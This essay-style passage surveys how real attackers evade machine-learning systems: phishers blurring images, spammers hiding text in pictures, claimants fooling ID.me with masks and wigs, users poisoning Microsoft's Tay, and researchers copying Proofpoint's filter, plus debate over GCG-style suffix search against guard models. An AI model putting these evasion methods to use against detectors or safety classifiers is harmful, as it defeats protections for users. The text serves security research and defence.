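Published threat models describe what attackers could do. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people from industry to study what attackers actually do. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

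One of their cases was a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. The detector sends pages it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, Apruzzese's group found 100 that they counted as adversarial examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the phishers used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

Other recorded cases show a similar pattern. The table draws on the NIST taxonomy and *Wild Patterns*:

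| Target | Attackers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based spam filters, from 2005 | Spammers | Put the message inside a picture, then added random noise to defeat text recognition |
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot | Twitter users | Fed it offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours |
| ID.me's face check for state benefits, late 2020 | Benefit claimants | Masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people, in over 80,000 attempts |
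| ID.me again, 2022 | One man, according to US prosecutors | Wigs and fake driving licences |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Security researchers | Trained a copy of the filter and used it to find weaknesses |

Only the researchers built a substitute model. None of the other attackers needed to keep their changes within a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a classifier certified against changes that small could still have accepted the man in the wig. These cases support Gilmer's argument that realistic attackers rarely need a change nobody can see.

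Companies seemed poorly prepared even for the attacks that researchers had described. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues reported on interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations worried more about poisoning than about adversarial examples. The interviews are six years old, and the companies' worries may not match the attacks they actually faced.

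*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. Outsiders can't see such a detector's weights and usually can't query it. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attacks.

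That argument is convincing for a detector hidden inside a company's network, but it does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, such as the open guard models that Shi and colleagues attacked. Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out that companies put compressed models on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to recover the parameters.

Apruzzese's phishing pages are also incomplete evidence about real attackers, because they were ones the detector was unsure about. That sample would leave out pages from an attacker who followed Biggio and Roli's reasoning and made the detector confidently wrong. It shows that many phishers use simple tricks, but others may use better ones that it missed.

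*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly answers the title of Apruzzese's paper. It accepts that a real attacker might not compute gradients, but assumes the attacker would still search in much the same way as GCG, the method behind the optimized suffixes, by testing random changes and keeping the best. In this view, the gradient makes the search more efficient, but the weakness exists without it. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests on similar grounds, as a way to measure a system against the worst case.

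None of the recorded incidents above involved membership inference, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses it, because membership queries look like ordinary customer queries. Phishing pages and disguises such as wigs leave traces that investigators can find.
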